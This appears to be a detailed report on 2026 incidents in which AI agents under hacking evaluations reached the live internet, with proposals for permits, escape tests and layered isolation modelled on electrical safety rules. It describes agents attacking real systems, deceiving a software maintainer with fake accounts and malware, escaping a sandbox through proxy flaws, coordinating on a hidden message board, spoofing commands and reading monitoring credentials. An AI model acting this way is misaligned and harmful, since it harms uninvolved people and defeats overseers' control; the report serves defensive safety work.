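Opus 4.7 attacked the system even though it had read its surroundings correctly. In answers to follow-up questions, it described the company as real 89% of the time and its access to the system as authorised 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorised this, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, the model's answers acknowledged every time that it had no permission. It almost never raised the question of permission unprompted.

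### Editing the evidence

Observing the models can't show whether their conclusions caused their actions, so Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from the changed version. In the table, "acted" means a model took further action against systems outside the exercise.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the target was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted in about 45% either way |
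| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | Acted in 67%, against 69% with no edit |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | Acted in 23%, almost always only by reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced by a fictional one | Never stopped, against 5.5% with no edit |
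| Internal research model | "This is real" inserted into its own reasoning | Always stopped |

Mythos 5's stated view of the world could change almost completely without changing what it did next, short of an outright statement that the host was on the public internet. Opus 4.7's actions depended on permission rather than realism. Better evidence about the network would have helped only the internal research model, and only if that model had drawn the right conclusion from it.

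These replays have limits because each began partway through a run, after the model had settled on a course of action. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the replies to the tested model's commands. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results. It is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the model's answers and its actions in another case, where it had attacked the maintainer of a public software project. They rewrote the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would cause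 harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every simulated continuation. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25.

The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used the invalid arguments more than any other model tested, but six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they wrote that attacking would harm real people.

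### Repeating the test in a simulation

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise. An AI model acting as an automated auditor ran it on an imitation of the internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, which had the lowest rate.

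In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually described the whole environment as fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it described the computers as real and the people as bots or actors.

The environment really was fake, and some of the auditor's messages may have sounded machine-written, so the models could have had good reasons for their conclusion. Anthropic also warns that the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such impossible tasks arise in ordinary use. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is more informative than the exact figures.

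A model can also become more careful when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Claude Opus 5.5 may have done better in their experiments partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). This may become more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that suspecting a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Believing that a network is only a test could therefore lead one model to attack and another to behave well, and neither result would show what the model does when it thinks the network is real.

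Anthropic's view changed as these results came in. On 30 July, the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, and said the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The July account had also presented it as somewhat encouraging that the internal research model stopped by itself on recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of backing off were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the attack would have had about an even chance of continuing for another 120 actions. If the model's decisions were closely linked, the attack might have continued indefinitely.

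### Using what the agent reports

An electrician would not trust a meter that had failed on a known live source. The incidents amount to an unplanned test of this kind for Mythos 5, because the networks were live throughout and it clearly recognised this at about 1% of its actions. Its judgement also depended on how far it had got with its plan and who it thought would see the answer. An agent's statement that it is in a simulation should therefore not be treated as evidence of isolation. AISI (2026) takes the compatible position that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

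An agent's statement that it may have reached a real system is useful because the testers can then stop the run and probe the network. A false alarm delays them by a few minutes. They don't need to decide first whether the agent is right, just as they don't need a second reading when a message from a supposedly closed sandbox reaches their listener.

Such a rule might have limited all four incidents. Mythos 5 made its remark about the real internet at action 81, more than 1,300 actions before its package went online. The internal research model noted a genuine certificate at action 613 and began scanning other machines around action 740. Opus 4.7 called its target a real website at action 1,820, about 20 actions before it started downloading users' email addresses. The early Opus 4.6 also raised the possibility that it had found unrelated machines. But it is easy to design a rule that fits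 known cases, and this one works only when models write such observations down, which they don't always do.

The agent's reasoning may be grounds for stopping a run but must never be grounds for clearing one, because a persuasive argument that the environment is simulated can mislead a monitor as well as the model. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not.

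Testers could also show each tool output to a fresh copy of the model, as Anthropic did afterwards. They would first need to know how often this check misclassifies a simulated service as real. A check that always returned "real" would have scored 100% on the Mythos 5 transcript but would be useless in a properly closed exercise full of realistic details.

An agent that has doubts also needs a way to act on them. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run, this time telling the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns of losing its target every time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task when it lost its target, and seven more times after that, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. Running the command once before the evaluation would probably have exposed the fault.

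## Tests run with internet access deliberately open

In July 2026, AISI ran hacking tests on agents it had deliberately connected to the internet. A probe sent from one of those sandboxes would have reached the internet, as expected, so checks for a closed network can't find a fault in such a test. They could have found the fault at Irregular, where the connection was open by mistake.

Some work is impossible on an isolated system. An electrician may have to trace a fault that disappears when the power is off, and a team testing an AI agent may want to know what it can do with the public information available to a human attacker. Whoever plans such work has to decide whether the reason for working without isolation is good enough and what will protect people instead.

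### When electricians may work live

Under subpart S, an employer must de-energise live parts before anyone works on or near them, with two main exceptions. Parts may stay live if switching them off would add to the danger, for example by stopping life-support equipment, an emergency alarm or the ventilation of a hazardous area. They may also stay live if switching them off is infeasible because of the equipment's design or operation. OSHA's examples of infeasibility are tests that only work on an energised circuit, and work on one circuit of a continuous chemical process that would otherwise have to shut down completely. The employer must demonstrate that an exception applies, and OSHA's examples don't include convenience. Parts below 50 volts to ground are exempt if leaving them live adds no risk of burns or arcs.

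The duty to protect people still applies under an exception. Only qualified workers may work on live parts, and they need suitable tools and protective equipment.

Subpart S doesn't require a written permit for this work, but NFPA 70E generally does. In the 2024 edition, the permit describes the circuit, the job, the reason for doing it live and the safe work practices. It also records the shock and arc-flash assessments, the means of keeping unqualified people away, and evidence that the crew was briefed. A responsible manager, safety officer or owner then signs it.

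NFPA exempts testing and troubleshooting from the permit if a qualified person does them with the right precautions, so an electrician doesn't need a permit to check for voltage. It would be a mistake to extend this exemption to AI evaluations just because they are also called tests. A hacking agent chooses its own actions for hours, whereas the electrician touches two terminals for a few seconds.

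Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 allow live work only if it is unreasonable for the conductor to be dead, it is reasonable for the person to work on it live, and suitable precautions are taken. An employer can meet the first condition and still fail the second. The regulations don't cover AI agents, but the same distinction applies well to them, because a good reason for wanting internet access doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

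### 122 runs on two practice networks

AISI tests AI models' hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. It was using seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

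In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is weak evidence that the other five models are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have about a 39% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

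In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task, found a real open-source project, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the code, then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied this and posted a supportive review from a second account, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours.

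The attack failed because a maintainer refused the change and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The agents also affected one another's runs. One left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often an agent would misbehave if it ran alone.

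### An alert about unusual traffic

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

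This was a quick response to the alert, but the first unsanctioned actions dated from up to three days earlier. The alert depended partly on luck. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, so if GitHub had been more permissive, the agent might have continued over an ordinary connection that nobody flagged.

### Errors in the task and missing rules

AISI had listed permitted and forbidden systems, but it had not told the agents what they could do on the internet or instructed them not to deceive people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Its technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

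In some runs, AISI also misconfigured the task prompt, which misled the agent into believing it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompt would not have kept every agent in scope.

AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face incident four days before AISI's evaluation began.

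*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, particularly after the OpenAI incident. Willison, a software developer, was most surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

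The criticism is persuasive about the lack of limits and live monitoring, but less so as an argument against ever running such a test, because AISI had a serious reason for opening the connection.

### What a sealed test can miss

Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read about newly discovered flaws and look up error messages. An agent that fails in a sealed range might succeed with an hour of searching. If the developer based its safeguards on the sealed result, they might be too weak, and the resulting attacks could harm far more people than a supervised test with internet access would.

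An open test can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a simulation. Before this incident, AISI had never seen an agent target real people with social engineering, and it probably wouldn't have seen this in a range that contained no people. Järviniemi and colleagues later reproduced similar attacks in simulations, without exposing anyone to them, but by then they knew from the incident what to simulate.

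In the researchers' later simulated evaluation, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may behave differently on a real network.

These arguments support some internet access, but not unrestricted access. AISI said it allowed the connection to let agents download tools and to match the conditions of a human attacker. A package proxy could meet most of the need for tools. Matching an attacker's conditions is harder, but much of what an attacker reads could come from a stored copy or a read-only connection. Agents don't need to open accounts or write to strangers for either purpose.

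Open internet access can also make the measurement worse. An agent that finds accounts left by an earlier agent doesn't start from the same position as that agent did, and one that spends a day deceiving a maintainer reveals little about its skill on the range. AISI varied the range and the model in this exercise but gave every agent internet access, so the results can't show how much that access helped.

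Before asking for an open connection, a team could check whether the test needs one by running it sealed, with a stock of tools and documents inside, and recording every outside request that the barrier blocks. If agents keep requesting a missing program, the team can add it. If they fail because they need live information that nobody can copy in advance, the team has a specific reason to open a route to that information.

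### From default access to justified access

After the incident, AISI decided to require testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into the cyber ranges. It also promised monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

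AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it made these changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has completed the first phase and can resume most of its evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber-security authority, helped with the work.

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company is improving its monitoring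 and plans to report on its models' behaviour more often.

In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An agent can cause this kind of trouble without hacking anything, since anyone can submit a form. A list of permitted websites would not prevent it if the police site were on the list, so testers also have to limit what an agent can do on each site.

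A complete suspension is sensible while a company works out what went wrong, but making it permanent would prevent a team from studying how an agent handles live websites before customers start using it on them.

### A permit for an AI evaluation

A permit for live electrical work requires one person to write down why the work has to be live and another to accept responsibility for it. The AI version below is inferred from NFPA's permit and the incidents above. Its example is a hacking test in which agents need current technical documentation.

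| Item | Closest item on NFPA's permit | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Justification for working live | Sealed trials failed because agents needed documentation that changes daily |
| Permitted destinations | Circuit, equipment and location | Two documentation sites, read-only; everything else blocked |
| Prohibited actions | Safe work practices | No accounts, messages, forms or uploads; no attacks outside the range |
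| Live monitoring | None | A program checks every action and connection; a named person is on duty |
| Stop authority | None | The person on duty can end any run without asking the test's leader |
| Expiry | None | After 72 hours, or as soon as the model, prompt, tools or destinations change |
| Approval | Signature of a manager, safety officer or owner | Someone who is not responsible for the test's deadline |

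In August, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards in outside tests, and how it sets expectations for scope, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions.

The entry for destinations would have made the largest difference at AISI. With a read-only connection to GitHub, an agent could still have downloaded tools, but it could not have created accounts or proposed a change. Tor would have been unavailable because it wasn't on the list. The team would still have had to probe every other route to confirm it was closed, just as an electrician working on one live circuit should isolate any others nearby that don't need to be live.

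The prohibited actions should be listed in the prompt and blocked by the network controls. The prompt alone would be too weak, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in simulation despite a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

Nobody could monitor a test like AISI's by reading everything. If the agents had produced their 212,000 messages evenly over three days, a person would have had to read about 50 a minute. Software has to do most of the monitoring, with someone available to respond when it raises an alarm. Anthropic's classifier looks for unexpected internet access, but when access is permitted, the monitor has to distinguish allowed use from forbidden use.

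### Why the permit should name the model

AISI mainly regretted keeping an old judgment about risk after the models had changed. If the permit expired with each new model, someone would have to make that judgment again. Järviniemi and colleagues provide evidence on how much the risk can differ between models. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

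| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
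| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

If a team had approved internet access for GPT-5.5 because of its 0% result, extending that approval to GPT-6 Astra would have been a serious mistake. The 0% result is also less reassuring than it looks. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, and a more open connection might remove those obstacles.

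The rates for newer Claude models may again be low partly because the models suspected they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. A low rate could support a permit application but would be a poor reason to drop the limits on destinations.

### People who never saw the permit

A crew working on a live switchboard attends a briefing, wears protective equipment and can keep bystanders out of the room. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived had none of these protections and had not agreed to take part. Testers can't keep bystanders off the internet, so they have to restrict the agent more tightly than an electrical permit restricts a trained worker.

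Testers can also prepare for failure. After its incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Before a test begins, a permit could name the person responsible for such cleanup and notification, list a contact at each permitted site, and require a record of everything an agent creates there. Site owners would also need a way to reach the testers, since in AISI's case a member of the public recognised the malware but could not tell whose agent had written it.

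## Isolation against an agent that searches for a way out

A list of permitted destinations protects people outside the test only if the agent can't get around it. Electricians seldom have this problem because electricity doesn't look for flaws in the equipment or learn from failed attempts, although it does flow along any path that exists, including one the electrician has forgotten.

Engineers can calculate the voltage needed to break through insulation. Dry air withstands roughly 3,000 volts per millimetre, so 480 volts won't jump the gap in an open disconnect, however long it is applied. Nobody can give a similar figure for a sandbox, because its strength depends on software flaws that people may not know about and on the skill of the agent looking for them, which tends to rise with each new model.

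Testers have to distinguish a path that is already open from one that an agent would have to create. A probe can find an open path because ordinary traffic passes along it. The other kind doesn't exist until the agent exploits a flaw, perhaps in a service it has permission to use. A probe sent before then gets no message out, and the tester correctly records the route as closed to that probe, but the agent might still exploit the flaw and reach the internet the next day.

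### How agents got out at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package proxy, the sandbox's permitted connection, to get past the restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face.

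The problem had started two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. It tried to reach them through the proxy and failed, but happened to leave a file there. The table lists what happened next, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving one another notes in the proxy |
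| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the proxy; around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the proxy |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the proxy fail, and OpenAI takes it offline |
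| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the proxy; agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to the agents |

Agents had unauthorised internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that exposed them. After the rebuild, they had it for 11 days. By then they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

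The notes in the proxy grew into a message board shared by agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents used it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

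The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had done it. Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Unlike in electrical lockout, one agent's failed attempt could therefore help hundreds of others.

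Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the search. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The July repair removed the route the agents had used and, as a side effect, wiped the message board, but it couldn't remove what the main model had learned. OpenAI says this model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Its engineers faced a model that had practised on the old version of the proxy, whereas an electrician who restores a failed isolation faces the same voltage as before.

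OpenAI has since changed both the sandbox and the rules for stopping a run. It removed the proxy from this research environment and moved high-risk code into virtual machines. Technical controls now bar high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that holds stored copies of web content. OpenAI also requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In June, staff let the run continue after an alert. Now, if a severe alert comes in and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

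### Would a check beforehand have prevented the incidents?

The case for checking isolation before work rests on four premises. This list is an inference from the electrical rules, but each premise can be compared with what happened in 2026.

1. The path was open before the run began.
2. A feasible check would have found it.
3. Someone would have stopped the run when the check failed.
4. Once closed, the path would have stayed closed.

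If all four hold, a check would have prevented the incident.

| Premise | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path already open | Yes | Yes, on purpose | No, agents had to create it |
| Feasible check would find it | Yes | Yes, but as expected | An ordinary probe wouldn't; an escape test might |
| Failed check stops the run | Probably | No failure to act on | Not in June |
| Path stays closed | Probably | Only if AISI had chosen to close it | No |

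The argument is strongest for Irregular, where Anthropic agrees that validating the internet paths beforehand would have helped. A failed check would probably have stopped the run, because the repair took less than a day and Anthropic halted all its hacking tests as soon as it suspected internet access. Tight deadlines might have tempted someone to continue the run, but a same-day repair would have caused little delay even on a 48-hour schedule.

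The fourth premise is less certain than it looks, even at Irregular. None of Anthropic's models deliberately tried to escape there, but none needed to, because the connection was open. Anthropic later gave its models simulated coding tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. If Irregular had closed the connection, some agents might have started looking for flaws in the barrier. Most would probably have failed, but the path would have stayed closed only if the sandbox could withstand them.

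The argument doesn't apply to AISI, whose mistake was the decision to open the connection without tighter limits.

The first premise was false in the OpenAI case, and an ordinary probe would not have met the second. But well before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had evidence that its isolation had failed. One team saw it in late May, and responders saw more in June. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. If someone had paused the tests in June until the proxy was gone, the July attack would probably not have happened. Failing to act on the evidence therefore mattered at least as much as the limits of any test.

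OpenAI stopped and repaired the system in July. An electrician would next verify the repair before going back to work. Testing whether the old route was closed would not have been enough, because the agents found another one. The team also needed to test for routes nobody had thought of.

### Letting the model try to escape

In an escape test, the testers ask the model to break out. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to run this kind of supervised trial escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and the test has no internet access.

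Anthropic also recommends running the test inside a second sandbox, because a model that succeeds has escaped the first. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for a public benchmark. A container with a deliberate weakness runs inside an outer sandbox that has no known vulnerabilities, and the flag is hidden in the outer sandbox. A model that breaks out of the container finds the flag but is still inside the outer sandbox.

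The closest electrical counterpart is probably a withstand test, in which a technician applies more than the working voltage to insulation to see whether it breaks down. A team could similarly give the model advantages it won't have in the real evaluation, such as more time, the sandbox's source code or hints about likely weak points. If the model still can't get out, the sandbox has some safety margin.

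The escape test should at least match the conditions of the real run. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when they had a larger reasoning budget, which is the amount of thinking they can do before they must finish. A test with a smaller budget than the real run could therefore miss a route that an agent would find during the run.

The length of an escape test matters for the same reason. If agents find a way out in one run in 10,000 and runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is only about 2% in 200 trial runs but about 86% in an evaluation of 20,000 runs. OpenAI's evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, so a sandbox could easily have passed a short escape test and still been likely to fail during the evaluation. If agents can share what they find, one escape may be enough to let many of them out.

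### When the model doesn't get out

A model may fail to escape because the sandbox is sound, because it isn't skilled enough, or because it didn't try its hardest. Only a sound sandbox makes the evaluation safe, but all three produce the same result. The tester has the same problem as an electrician whose meter reads zero but may be broken.

A positive control would help here too, although applying one to escape tests is an inference. The team makes a copy of the sandbox, plants a known flaw in it, and asks the model to escape from the copy before and after it tries the real one. If the model misses the planted flaw, its failure to escape from the real sandbox is little evidence that the real sandbox is secure. The benchmark by Marchand and colleagues could suggest flaws to plant, since it covers configuration mistakes, excessive permissions and weaknesses in the software that runs containers.

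Finding the planted flaw shows that the model could find that flaw and was willing to report it, but a real flaw may be much harder to find. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, already scores too high for the benchmark to distinguish it from a stronger model. An easy planted flaw has the same weakness as a strong source used to check a non-contact voltage tester.

The control also can't rule out that a model recognises the test, reports the planted flaw and conceals a real one. No published account of the 2026 incidents describes a model deliberately failing an escape test, but a team that relied on the tested model alone would have no way to notice. The team could also have a different developer's model and human specialists look for flaws, since they are less likely to share any reason the tested model has to conceal one.

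An escape test, which checks whether a sandbox holds, is different from a test of whether a model will try to escape uninvited. In Anthropic's simulated tasks, the share of runs with an escape attempt ranged from 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The 0% is good news about Mythos 5.1's conduct, but it is no evidence of any sandbox's strength, because a model that never tries to escape doesn't test the sandbox.

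A successful escape is much easier to interpret because it proves that the sandbox has a flaw, no matter how hard the model tried. Anthropic therefore uses escape attempts by unreleased models to find and repair weaknesses in its virtual machines.

### Layers that don't fail together

No test can show that a sandbox has no unknown flaws, so a team needs another safeguard behind it. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It has also added controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

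A searching agent makes extra layers less effective than they look on paper, because it can keep what it has gained. Suppose that an agent has a 5% chance each day of getting through each of two independent layers. The chance that both fail on the same day is only 0.25%. But if a breached layer stays breached, the chance that the agent is through both after 30 days is

(1 − 0.95^30)² ≈ 0.62,

or 62%. If staff notice each breach and restore the layer by the end of the day, the agent has to get through both on the same day, and its chance over the 30 days falls to about 7%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a second layer needs an alarm on the first.

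On 9 July, according to OpenAI's records, an agent gained control of the machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls, the second layer of isolation, refused the connection. The agent then got around these controls through the package proxy. If the refused connection had triggered an alarm that stopped the run, the run would have ended more than a day before agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

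The layers also have to be separate in practice. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared a single credential for the proxy, which gave them a common weakness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents were eventually able to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials could tamper with the tool meant to detect its break-in, a risk electricians don't face when they test a circuit with a meter, although the meter can still break.

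Agents may also alter the record of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found spoofed commands, all of them small cases, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In these, the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile from the published details, but both are a reason to keep one record that the agent can't write to, such as a log kept by a listener outside the sandbox.

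### Proving that a boundary holds

A test tries some of an agent's possible actions, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that a particular piece of software around an AI model will enforce its rules whatever the model does. They treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions and don't analyse how it works.

The software they study is an agentic framework, the program that receives a model's requested actions and carries them out. At each step i, the framework is in a state sᵢ, the model requests an action aᵢ, and the framework produces an external effect eᵢ and moves to the next state. A policy, written Π, specifies which steps are allowed. The theorem concludes that

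Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true for every i ≥ 0,

for any sequence of actions. A refused action counts as a step with no effect.

Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then show that every step of the detailed model matches a permitted step of the simplified one. Since the two models start in matching states and each step preserves the match, the detailed model can never take a forbidden step. They verify the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

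Applying the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework, produced a program that lets an agent read files only in its own folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. A more capable model can't talk or reason its way past these limits, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model chooses its actions.

The guarantee does depend on other assumptions. Every external effect must pass through the interface that the proof describes, because the guarantee doesn't cover any other route out. The proof also doesn't cover flaws in the operating system, the hardware or the software that runs the program. Someone also has to write the correct policy. In one trial, an AI system writing the formal description left a field empty, so a rule about that field was true only because it had nothing to apply to, much as a meter can read zero because its probe is touching paint.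 The faulty description passed all three of the researchers' quality checks.

Such a proof would not have covered the way out that OpenAI's agents found, because they used flaws in supporting software, which the theorem leaves to other protections. Hacking agents also usually need a command line, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose one reduces the guarantee to whatever the command line allows.

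The method looks more promising for the permitted connection. A service that does nothing but accept the names of approved packages might be small enough to verify. It would give an agent much less to attack than a full package proxy with user accounts and administrative functions, although the computer running it would still need separate protection.

### Containment or conduct

People disagree about whether the root failure in these incidents was the containment or the models' behaviour. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Willison was not surprised by the AISI incident, which suggests a similar view.

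There are good reasons to put containment first. Closing the connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular whichever model was running. Testers also run these evaluations partly because they don't yet know how a new model behaves, so relying on its good behaviour to keep the test safe would be circular. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

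The argument for blaming the agents' conduct is that a gap in isolation doesn't force an agent to use it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents at OpenAI realised the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined in anyway. A few refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." The agents that refused had the same access as the others, so containment can't explain why they acted differently.

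The investigation mostly covered one week in July and didn't examine the training incidents in May. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Their evidence is strong on what the agents wrote and did, but it can't establish which part of the training led to that behavior.

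Anthropic has some evidence that training affects whether a model attacks. It built a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, with an impossible task, an exploitable package manager and a message board of attack instructions. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. The simulated barriers were the same for every model, so training made the difference. The production models may have behaved well partly because they suspected a test, but the contrast is still large.

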